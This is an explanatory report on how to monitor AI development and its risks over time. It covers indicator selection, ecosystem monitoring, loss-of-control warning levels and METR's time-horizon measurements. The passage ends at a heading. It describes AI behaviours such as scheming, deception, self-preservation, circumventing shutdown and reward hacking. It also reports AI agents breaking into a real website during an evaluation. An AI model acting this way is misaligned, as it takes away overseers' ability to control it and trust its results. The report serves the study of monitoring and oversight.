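# Indicators and Monitoring for Tracking AI Risk over Time

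## What it means to monitor AI development and its risks

AI monitoring means repeatedly measuring the same things across many developers, models and users to track how AI and its risks are changing and act on those changes. The measurements include the computing power that companies use for training, models' scores on hacking tests, and the number of confirmed crimes in which AI played a part. Much of the method comes from environmental monitoring, the repeated measurement of air, water, climate, species or habitats to detect change and guide management.

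Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguish monitoring from measurement in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Monitoring is "the process of operationalizing measurement over time", which involves deciding what to measure, finding or building a tool to measure it, and using that tool repeatedly so that later readings can be compared with earlier ones.

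A one-off evaluation measures an AI system at a single point in time. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit which found that commercial face-analysis software performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its software in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found demographic disparities. Both audits assessed products as they were at the time, but companies keep updating deployed systems with new data. A product that passes in March may fail in September, and evaluators will catch the failure only if they repeat the test under the same conditions.

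Supervision of a single deployed system is continuous but narrow. A company that runs a chatbot may pass every answer through a classifier, a program that flags dangerous text, so that it can block an answer before the user sees it. This tells the company only about its own product. If an attacker gives up and downloads another developer's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, the company sees fewer flagged answers, which looks like an improvement. Detecting that the attacker has moved requires gathering information across many developers and models.

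Forecasters estimate values that nobody can measure yet, and they need monitoring both for data to extrapolate from and for a record to score their forecasts against. For example, a forecaster might put a 40% chance on some model completing a given set of attacks by next summer, when a monitoring team would record whether one did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict human-level AI, lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the field's gaps. It proposes a dashboard that would add three kinds of data to existing figures on computing power and cost: the share of research-engineering tasks that AI agents complete, developers' reported results against risk thresholds, and the use of autonomous agents in critical work.

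### Indicators, baselines and lead time

An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they think it reflects something important that they cannot observe directly. In a hypothetical example, a council wants to protect the trout in a river below a farming district. It cannot inspect every field, so each month, at the same bridge, it measures phosphorus, a nutrient that washes off fertilized land. Over five years the readings average 0.05 milligrams per litre, and this average becomes the baseline, the level against which the council judges change. In March of the sixth year the reading is 0.12. Algae feed on the phosphorus and bloom in June. Bacteria use up oxygen as they break down the dead algae, and in August wardens collect 400 dead trout.

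Phosphorus is a leading indicator here because it tends to rise before the harm occurs. The count of dead trout is a lagging indicator because it rises only afterward. The lead time was five months, from the warning in March to the deaths in August. An early warning is less certain, since the same phosphorus reading of 0.12 might have led to no bloom in a cool summer with fast water. Dead trout are firmer evidence, but they come too late for the council to prevent the harm. Oxygen in the water falls after the phosphorus rises and before the trout die, so whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which event is the concern.

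Misuse of AI for cyberattacks has much the same structure. In another invented example, a testing institute gives the same 50 hacking tasks every quarter to the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. For a year the best model solves 10 or 11 of them, which is the baseline. In the second quarter of the next year, the best model solves 27. Investigators had been confirming about four AI-assisted break-ins a quarter, but in the fourth quarter they confirm 19, six months after the test score rose. Real incident reports also lag, because they can record misuse only after it has begun. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that in September 2025 it detected attackers who were already using Claude to automate cyberattacks.

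The count of break-ins can also mislead because it rises when more attackers use AI, when investigators get better at recognizing AI's part in an attack, or when a new law obliges victims to report. The observation process is everything that determines whether a real event gets recorded, and a change in that process can look exactly like a change in the world. Growth in AI use causes a similar confusion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) argues that, without data on how widely people deploy AI, incident reports will probably lead readers to think the technology is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common.

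### The 2021 proposal for government monitoring

Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark, of Anthropic, started from developments that had caught governments unprepared, including deepfakes and the spread of facial recognition through private firms such as Clearview AI. When officials wanted to know about AI, they convened experts, which was slow and infrequent. In other fields they had regularly updated figures, such as inflation for the economy, traffic counts for roads, and case data during the Covid-19 pandemic.

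The data needed to track AI progress already existed, because researchers posted their papers openly and competed on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with published scores. Work on face recognition and synthetic media began years before the products arrived, so a government that had followed the scores could have prepared. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that calling in experts when something happens is sometimes the best method, but pointed out that officials often need a continuous series of measurements to notice that something is happening.

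They wanted governments to monitor two things. The first was systems already in use, including their biases, their robustness in unfamiliar conditions and the harm they do. The second was capabilities still in development, which officials could track through publication counts, benchmark scores and the maturity of AI in chosen fields, such as security. A spike in research on AI for cyberoffence, for example, might prompt a government to spend more on defence. Comparing two trends can also give officials a reason to act that neither gives alone, for instance if offensive applications were developing much faster than defensive ones.

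Inputs were especially important in the scheme because they can give earlier signs than test scores. A developer has to assemble chips, data and money before it has a model to test. Researchers had also found that the performance of language models varied regularly with the computing power used to train them. A record of who was using large amounts of computing power would therefore give officials early notice of who was likely to have a highly capable system.

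The proposal gave governments the central role and asked them to build the necessary infrastructure in-house. They would set the objectives and keep the core datasets and search tools, but might contract out some of the work to universities or private firms. The two authors most feared that a government might pay for a "measurement body" whose findings never reached decision-makers. The proposal recommended starting with small pilots, each for a named policy need. One would record concrete cases of harm at the national level, and another would track which actors controlled the talent, data and computing power.

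Whittlestone and Clark also predicted three consequences if governments did not take up the idea. Firms would deploy harmful technology that governments lacked the tools to address, the information gap between state and industry would widen and lead to hurried laws, and private money would pay for measurement that served commercial interests. Five years later, some evidence supports the second prediction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their foundation models, the large models on which others build products, declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It also found that the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. The Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, add in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* that independent testing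 does not always confirm what developers report.

Public bodies did take up parts of the plan, so this is not a clean test of the prediction. The OECD, for example, now has an index that combines indicators of national AI capabilities, similar to the comparison between countries described in the 2021 paper. Expectations have also risen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades monitoring capacity and reserves its top tier for cases where monitoring, periodic reporting, early warning and updating are all in place. Basic monitoring alone earns a C, the second-lowest grade.

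Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek more information about a commercial system than an ordinary customer could get, and this is the part of their proposal that has aged worst. The limit works for a face recognition product on open sale but works badly for a developer that uses its strongest models internally before selling them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that many of the most informative signs of automated AI research, such as the share of code that AI agents write, are proprietary.

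### From single systems to the ecosystem

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists ecosystem monitoring among six technical capacities that AI governance requires, and defines it as "understanding and studying the evolving landscape of AI development and application, and associated impacts". Another of the six is assessment, the evaluation of AI systems. The paper treats assessment separately for data, computing power, models and deployment, whereas ecosystem monitoring spans all four. For example, an assessor might conclude that a model can write working attack code. Someone monitoring the ecosystem would ask how many models can do so, who has access to them, whose chips they run on, and how all that compares with last year.

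Reuel and colleagues divide the open problems into four areas. The first is clarifying risks, which requires step-by-step accounts of how harms could occur and better incident reporting, since existing databases draw on public sources and probably miss many cases. The second is predicting developments and impacts. Researchers have measured trends in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and algorithmic efficiency, but they still lack comparable figures on how different industries use AI and how accurate past extrapolations have been. The third is the environmental impact of AI itself, through energy use, cooling water, and the mining of minerals for chips. The fourth is mapping the supply chain, so that authorities can find the right point to intervene and can trace smuggled chips.

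This definition includes forecasting in ecosystem monitoring. That is reasonable, since the same people often do both, but keeping records and predictions apart helps when reading a result. The definition also covers governments. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) applies it to the state, treating signs of machine-written text in public documents as an indicator of how much officials use AI.

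The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a statement of research priorities from a meeting with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It distinguishes system monitoring, which helps developers oversee their own products, from ecosystem monitoring, which helps the rest of society oversee the field. The methods it lists for ecosystem monitoring include tracing how people use models, establishing the origin of AI-generated content and of models in circulation, authenticating AI agents on the web, tracking hardware, and logging what AI systems do.

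After a second meeting in May 2026, the contributors revised the text. They moved ecosystem monitoring from the chapter on control to a new one on societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunction had persuaded them that prevention was not enough. They also gave prominence to developers' internal use of AI, for which even basic measures are missing, such as how research effort is divided between people and machines. They warned that adversaries can circumvent most methods of ecosystem monitoring and that implementation has large gaps.

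Circumvention can leave the most careful offenders out of monitoring data, and they may well be the ones a government most wants to find. An attacker can spread requests over several accounts, disguise their purpose, or strip the watermark (a hidden mark of origin) from a generated image. Patchy implementation can create a false trend. Suppose three of ten equally popular image generators add watermarks, and a year later six do. The number of marked images doubles, even though people have generated no more images than before.

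### What environmental monitoring offers

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The concentration there rises and falls by several parts per million with the seasons, while the underlying increase in the early years was only about one part per million a year. A few months of readings would have shown mostly the growth and decay of plants, so it took a long series from one place to show the trend clearly. AI has few such series, partly because benchmarks stop being useful for measuring progress once the best models solve nearly every problem.

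Standard protocols make such series possible even with thousands of observers. In the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which began in 1966, volunteers drive a fixed route, stop 50 times, and record every bird they see or hear in three minutes at each stop. These rules keep the effort the same from year to year, so a change in the count is more likely to reflect a change in the bird population, even though volunteers don't count every bird. An AI test needs equivalent rules about tasks, time and tools.

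Ecologists also have models for what observers miss. If *N* birds are present and an observer detects each with probability *p*, the expected count is *C* = *N* × *p*, and an estimate of the true number is *C* / *p*. If there are 80 birds and an observer notices half of them, the count is 40. If a sharper observer notices three quarters of the same 80 the next year, the count is 60. Dividing each count by *p* gives 80 in both years, so the 50% rise in the raw count comes entirely from the change of observer. The difficulty is learning *p*, which ecologists estimate from repeat visits or from pairs of observers. This will be harder for covert misuse of AI, because the people responsible are trying to avoid detection.

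Some environmental programmes also base management decisions on their monitoring results. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used surveys of breeding ducks and ponds to choose each season's hunting rules from a short list of options. The surveys therefore have a user and a deadline, which Whittlestone and Clark feared an AI measurement body would lack.

Monitoring AI differs from monitoring ecosystems in one basic respect, which is that AI developers read the reports and can change their behavior in response. IBM changed its software after an audit, and Whittlestone and Clark hoped to encourage more such changes by having governments publish rankings that companies would compete to do well in. But a company can also raise its score without making its product safer. Environmental regulators face a similar problem, since a factory's managers may hold back its discharge on the day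 an inspector takes samples.

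## Choosing what to monitor

People who monitor AI could track papers, chips, test scores, downloads, banned accounts or court cases, but no agency has the resources to follow all of these for years, so they have to choose. Marine scientists faced the same problem with the ocean, and the procedure they developed, the Integrated Ecosystem Assessment, is a good place to start.

### The Integrated Ecosystem Assessment

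Levin, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) wrote *Integrated Ecosystem Assessments* for managers of coasts and fisheries, who had plenty of research on the poor state of the sea but little advice on how to respond. Their procedure starts by setting objectives, because an indicator can only be judged against a purpose, and ends by checking whether the managers' actions worked.

In the first step, scoping, managers, scientists and local people agree on what they want to protect and what threatens it. Around Tillamook Bay in Oregon, where dairy farms and forestry share a watershed with salmon and shellfish, participants began with about 150 proposed actions. After small-group discussions with a local facilitator, they chose three: limiting livestock's access to streams, protecting and restoring tidal wetlands, and upgrading forest roads. Levin and colleagues report that scoping often determines whether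 an assessment succeeds. It also depends on an authority that can act on the result. Without one, scientists keep debating causes but have nobody to advise. This condition is hard to meet for AI because developers, chip suppliers and the companies that attackers target often answer to different regulators in different countries.

Next, scientists choose the indicators. Levin and colleagues recommend criteria from the fisheries scientists Rice and Rochet, who wanted indicators that are directly observable, rest on well-defined theory, make sense to the public and have a historical record. Scientists and managers weight the criteria and score the candidates against them.

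Five criteria matter in almost any field: sensitivity, specificity, lead time, cost and link to action. The phosphorus readings from the trout river are sensitive if they rise whenever a bloom is coming, and specific if they stay low when none is. Their lead time was five months. Their cost is a laboratory fee and the expense of a monthly trip to the bridge. Their link to action is clear because a high reading gives the council a reason to restrict fertilizer, whereas the council could do little about the weather.

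People tend to underrate specificity. Suppose a harm surges in 5 months out of 60, and an indicator has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The indicator rises in 4 of the 5 bad months, but also in 11 of the 55 quiet ones. Only 4 of the 15 alarms are real, so officials who act on them will usually be wrong and may soon stop acting. The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer, which makes it hard to get reliable early warning of an AI catastrophe.

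Scientists can test an indicator before they spend money on it. Levin and colleagues describe how the modeller Fulton did this with a simulated marine ecosystem, whose true state was known. A second program sampled the simulated ecosystem with realistic errors, as real monitoring would. Fulton then calculated the candidate indicators from those samples and checked how closely they matched the ecosystem's true state. The same method would suit covert misuse of AI, where nobody knows the true figures.

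In the risk analysis, scientists estimate how likely each indicator is to reach or remain in an undesirable state. They can start with little effort by asking experts about the scale, intensity and consequences of each threat, then drop the minor threats. Next, they score the remaining indicators for exposure to harm and ability to recover, and build full quantitative models only for those that still seem at risk. In Washington State's Puget Sound, researchers set out to estimate the ability to recover by disturbing a computer model of the ecosystem and measuring how long it took to return to its earlier state.

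In management strategy evaluation, modellers simulate each policy and compare its effects on the indicators before anyone adopts it. When scientists did this for fisheries in southeast Australia, no policy came out best on every goal, so managers had to decide which goals to favour. Managers can also use the simulations to find unnecessary indicators. If they would pick the same policy whatever an indicator's value, they can stop tracking it.

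Once managers act, they keep monitoring to find out whether the action worked, and the cycle begins again. Programmes often do too little of this monitoring. Levin and colleagues cite a review of 23,000 projects to restore salmon habitat, which found that more than a third had too little monitoring to tell whether they had succeeded. More than two thirds reported success, although fewer than half had clear criteria for it.

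Theich full procedure has little track record. By 2009, managers had applied parts of it, but no assessment had fully combined many uses of the ocean with many objectives. Tyack, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, found that many jurisdictions had developed such assessments, but judged that neither theory nor data were yet good enough to manage several pressures at once. The procedure is therefore useful for AI mostly because it requires people to say what they want to protect, and what they could do to protect it, before they collect any data.

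### From cause to harm

Environmental agencies often arrange their indicators along a chain of five links: driver, pressure, state, impact and response. In the trout river, the driver is demand for food and the pressure is fertilizer washing off the fields. The state is the condition of the water, including its phosphorus and oxygen levels. The impact is the dead trout, and the response is what the council does about them. Tyack and colleagues use a shorter chain, from human activities to stressors (anything that pushes a living system out of its normal range) to effects. Regulators usually control activities but care about effects, so someone has to study how one leads to the other.

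The table sets out an illustrative chain for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

| Link | What happens | Indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Attacking skill becomes cheap | Cost of solving a task from a fixed hacking test with the cheapest open-weight model that can do it | Attackers who already had the skill, and buyers who cannot use the model well |
| Pressure | Criminals use AI in attacks | Number of accounts that developers ban for attempted intrusion | People who run open-weight models privately, and requests that look innocent |
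| State | Companies' systems are exposed | Share of a fixed sample of servers that still lack a critical security update after 14 days | Stolen passwords, deceived employees and flaws that nobody has published |
| Impact | Attackers break in with AI's help | Confirmed AI-assisted break-ins per quarter | Victims who stay silent, and attacks in which AI left no trace |
| Response | Defenders act | Median days between a developer detecting misuse and the targets receiving a warning | Whether the warning prevented anything |

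The number of banned accounts is the most misleading of these indicators. In a small simulation like Fulton's, 1,000 attackers might use AI in the first year, 80% of them through a developer's own service. If developers ban a tenth of those, that makes 80 bans. In the second year there are 1,500 attackers, but only 40% still use a developer's service because open-weight models have improved. At the same detection rate, bans fall by a quarter to 60, even though the number of attackers has risen by half.

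Reading the links together helps officials avoid mistaking a fall in bans for a fall in misuse. Suppose that over the same period bans fall, the cost of solving a task drops from $40 to $5, the share of servers without the update stays at 30%, and confirmed break-ins rise from 4 a quarter to 19. Bans and break-ins could have moved in opposite directions because attackers switched to models that no developer watches, or because investigators became better at recognizing AI's part in an attack. A team could largely settle which explanation is right by re-examining a sample of the first year's cases with the second year's methods.

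The chain is still a simplification. Break-ins also depend on how many employees fall for fraudulent emails and how readily victims pay ransoms, and Tyack and colleagues stress that monitoring each stressor separately is not enough to show how they interact. Cheap AI may help attackers far more against a neglected network than against a well-maintained one. Responses also affect earlier links. If companies install updates faster, attackers may switch to stolen passwords, and the state indicator will improve without any fall in break-ins. Published estimates of how fast models' hacking ability is growing cover only the driver, so even a very good estimate does not measure the other four links.

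### Canary capabilities

A chain narrows the search for indicators but leaves many candidates at each link. Testers could examine hundreds of a model's abilities, most of which have little to do with serious harm. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) complained that projects tracking AI progress made no systematic attempt to separate the important markers from the rest. Expert surveys produced dates for distant events but didn't show what to look for in the meantime.

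Cremer and Whittlestone call a milestone a canary if many others depend on it, so that its arrival gives early notice of theirs. The term comes from the birds that coal miners took underground because they succumbed to foul air before people did. To find canaries, experts first list the milestones on the way to an event of concern. Together they then draw a map, with an arrow from each milestone to those that depend on it, and pick out the milestones that underpin many others.

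As an invented example, suppose the experts list six milestones toward an AI system that can break into a company's network without human help: writing a deceptive email, finding a flaw in unfamiliar software, writing code to exploit it, moving from one computer to the next, hiding the traces, and recovering from mistakes during a long task. They judge that four of the other milestones depend on recovering from mistakes and that none depends on writing the email. Recovery from mistakes is therefore the canary, even though deceptive emails would be more likely to make the news.

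Cremer and Whittlestone argue that AI has already progressed in this way. Methods for training many-layered neural networks arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast advances in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted the warnings to reach the public early enough for citizens to debate a technology before it arrived.

The map is the weak point because it records only how experts believe abilities depend on each other. They may be judging by how people learn, and AI need not develop abilities in the same order. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI's abilities as jagged: a system might write code at an expert level and still fail at elementary physical reasoning. A system could therefore reach the event by a route that isn't on the map.

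If the experts publish a dated map, others can later check whether they chose the canary badly. The choice was wrong if the milestones that depend on the canary arrive before it, or if the canary arrives and nothing follows for years. There is little evidence either way so far. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of the method, contains a first attempt at a map for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2021 paper adds an example on the harms of language models, such as damage to democracy. These examples illustrate the method, which Cremer and Whittlestone call a prototype, but don't test it.

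### Indications and warning

Intelligence analysts have long had to watch adversaries who hide their preparations. In a method called indications and warning, analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving field hospitals toward the border, and then look for evidence of each item. The movement of field hospitals is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of a new one is an indication.

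Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to loss of control, a hypothetical state in which operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, names seven potential indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behavior. Each is only a theoretical sign until someone documents a case. For example, a recorded case of a model circumventing a shutdown mechanism would be an indication of self-preservation.

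Analysts therefore need a theory of how people could lose control and a file of documented cases. They use these to assign a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation, and at Level 5 control mechanisms have failed and corrections do not work. At Level 1, indications have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator, and Level 3 requires consistent patterns across deployments. The criteria for Level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but it is unclear from the wording whether meeting one of them is enough.

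This scale distinguishes controlled evaluations from deployed systems, but an incident in July 2026 fits neither description well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they did so during a cyber evaluation, so the agents were under test but the victim was real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the method to this and other incidents in which models took unauthorized actions against real systems, and finds a "concerning convergence" of behaviors that includes deception and unauthorized resource acquisition.

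It is harder to show that the list of indicators itself is wrong. Nobody has seen the end state, so nobody can check whether these behaviors precede it. According to the report, all seven have already appeared in experiments and in deployed systems, so their presence alone no longer distinguishes a dangerous year from a safe one. Analysts could instead compare how common they are with a nearer outcome, such as how often operators fail to stop or reverse a system. The list would be a poor one if the seven behaviors became much more common over several years and such failures did not.

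The case file is also biased. When more researchers look for deception, they find more of it. In commercial products, deception may instead be undercounted because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the report notes, people often dismiss it as a glitch.

### Key risk indicators

For some kinds of misuse, experts can build a risk model by breaking a scenario into the steps that lead to harm and estimating the probability of each. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses risk models to choose indicators, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then builds a risk model and looks for measurable signals of the risk, called key risk indicators.

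Campos and colleagues give an example from cybercrime that uses a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The experts would determine which hacking task a model must be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company (a large US firm) by ten percentage points. A set of tasks chosen this way becomes the test.

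Some invented numbers show how a risk model guides the choice. Suppose the group has to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and install the malware before defenders react. Its chances at each step, given success at the one before, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The experts think a capable model would raise the chance of writing the exploit from 0.4 to 0.8, which by itself would bring the overall chance to 0.20. They think it would raise the chance of finding a flaw only from 0.5 to 0.6, which by itself would bring the overall chance to 0.12. The developer should therefore concentrate on testing whether its models can write exploits.

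The result is a test score with a stated real-world meaning, for which the developer can set a threshold. Campos and colleagues also want developers to track external indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime or better tools to run alongside the models, because risk can rise even when the model stays the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses developers' published safety policies against the same indicators and calls for developers to justify their thresholds with a risk model.

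The claim is specific enough for an experiment to refute. Researchers could randomly assign teams to attack a test network with or without a model that passes the tasks. If, in a large trial, teams with the model succeeded 11% of the time and teams without it 10%, that would mean the developer chose the wrong tasks or the experts overestimated their importance.

These figures are less precise than they look, though. If each of the three starting probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the overall chance could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%, a range much wider than the ten-point rise. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such quantitative links between capabilities and risks are still hard to establish.

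A risk model can also leave out a route to harm. Campos and colleagues therefore call for open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers that nobody has listed. Their example is a model that can take in very long documents. It might help someone build a biological weapon by using material the person supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. A developer whose indicators covered only what the model had learned in training would miss this risk.

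For cyberattacks, key risk indicators seem to be the best of these methods, because attackers' steps are familiar and researchers can rehearse them on test networks. Researchers can't yet do the same for loss of control, so analysts have to rely more on documented behavior. Canary maps are most useful for abilities that are still some way off, when there are no cases to document and any probability would be a guess.

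### Measuring what is easy to count

One objection is that programmes end up measuring whatever is easy to count. This is often true, partly because of the selection criteria. Low cost and a long historical record are legitimate reasons to prefer an indicator, but both favour things that people already count.

Suppose an agency scores two candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with 5 the best. The number of papers on AI and hacking gets 2 for sensitivity, 1 for specificity, 4 for lead time, 5 for cost and 1 for link to action, a total of 13. A yearly trial of how much a model helps novices to hack gets 4, 5, 3, 1 and 4 on the same criteria, a total of 17, so the agency should run the trial. But if the agency is short of money and counts cost three times, the number of papers scores higher, by 23 to 19. A minimum score for link to action would help, because an agency that rejected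 anything with a 1 on that criterion would rule out the papers regardless of cost.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contains some evidence of this tendency to favor what is easy to count. It rates trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, and forecasts of economic impact as weak ones. Robust here means consistent and independent, not necessarily accurate at predicting dates. Some of the best-documented signals are therefore only distantly connected to effects on people.

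The same report cites METR's randomized trial of coding tools from early 2025, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey would have been far cheaper than the trial, but it would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

Easy measures still have value. Computing power, for example, is useful as an early sign. But it is a mistake to track only these measures and assume that nothing is happening at the links without data.

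*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies gaps mostly in the harder measurements. Real-time indicators are missing, and independent researchers have not systematically checked the influential forecasting models. Forecasters also need more questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that others can score their accuracy, and capability tests degrade faster than anyone replaces them. Language models drafted most of the paper under the direction of RAND researchers, who checked and revised it. Because the paper is about the arrival of human-level AI, its list of gaps is incomplete for someone monitoring misuse.

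The report finds no validated model of how a technical capability leads to changes in society, a gap that also matters for misuse. It recommends collecting figures on how many companies deploy AI tools, how many programmers use them and for which tasks. The cyber chain has a similar gap at the pressure link, where nobody can easily count what people do with open-weight models.

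## Measuring AI capability repeatedly with a comparable yardstick

The testing institute in the earlier example could treat a rise from 11 solved tasks to 27 as progress because it gave every model the same 50 tasks. In practice, testers have to change their tests because models eventually solve nearly every task, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and answers leak into the data that companies use to train new models.

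METR's time horizon is a good case for studying these problems because METR has changed the measure several times and published how the results changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

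### Tasks and human timings

Since January 2026 the test has had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has a clear goal, so a program can check the result.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). The professionals know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results, compares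 a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

These timings are quite uncertain. When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task that a researcher estimates at 12 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

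METR also leaves out attempts that people failed, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis, found that accounting for these failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

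METR has each model attempt every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the job properly. An evaluation takes at least a week or two. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release, so the strongest model on its chart may not be the strongest in existence.

### Reading a horizon from the curve

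Models complete most short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

*P* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

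Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 0.6. The curve gives it a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *P* is 0.8, which requires

exp(−0.6 × *d*) = 1/4, so *d* = ln 4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3,

where *d* is the number of doublings between *t* and *h*. Since 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. (METR uses natural logarithms, which turn the same slope into about 0.87.) With a steeper curve the two horizons are closer together. If *b* were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 54 minutes.

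The relevant horizon depends on the use. An attacker who can keep retrying unnoticed might accept a 50% success rate, but one who gets a single chance would want much better odds.

A model may always solve some tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon and always fail others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

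The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can still be used to rank models, but equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in capability.

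### When the test changes

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a new edition of the test, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. It usually removed or revised a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass by reward hacking. If all the revised tasks came from the first edition, only 102 of the original 170 stayed unchanged.

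METR also moved the test to different software, Inspect. To check whether this affected the results, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and Inspect. With Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both, and their horizons hardly differed. It concluded that the new tasks and random variation accounted for most of the change between editions.

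The table shows how five of the models did on each edition.

| Model | 50% horizon, first edition (minutes) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the first edition and 59 times on the second. Comparing GPT-4's figure from the first edition with GPT-5's from the second would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong on either edition. The second edition also made progress since 2023 look faster.

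METR made this comparison for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the first edition. Of the others, some were too far from the frontier to be worth the effort, and some were no longer publicly available. The oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For the oldest models, METR added the first edition's figures to the new series, so the early part of its long-run trend comes from a different test than the recent part.

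METR corrected its results again on 3 March 2026, this time without changing any tasks. Its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This error raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, and fixing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate the correction, so they are not comparable with those METR published afterwards.

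### Running out of long tasks

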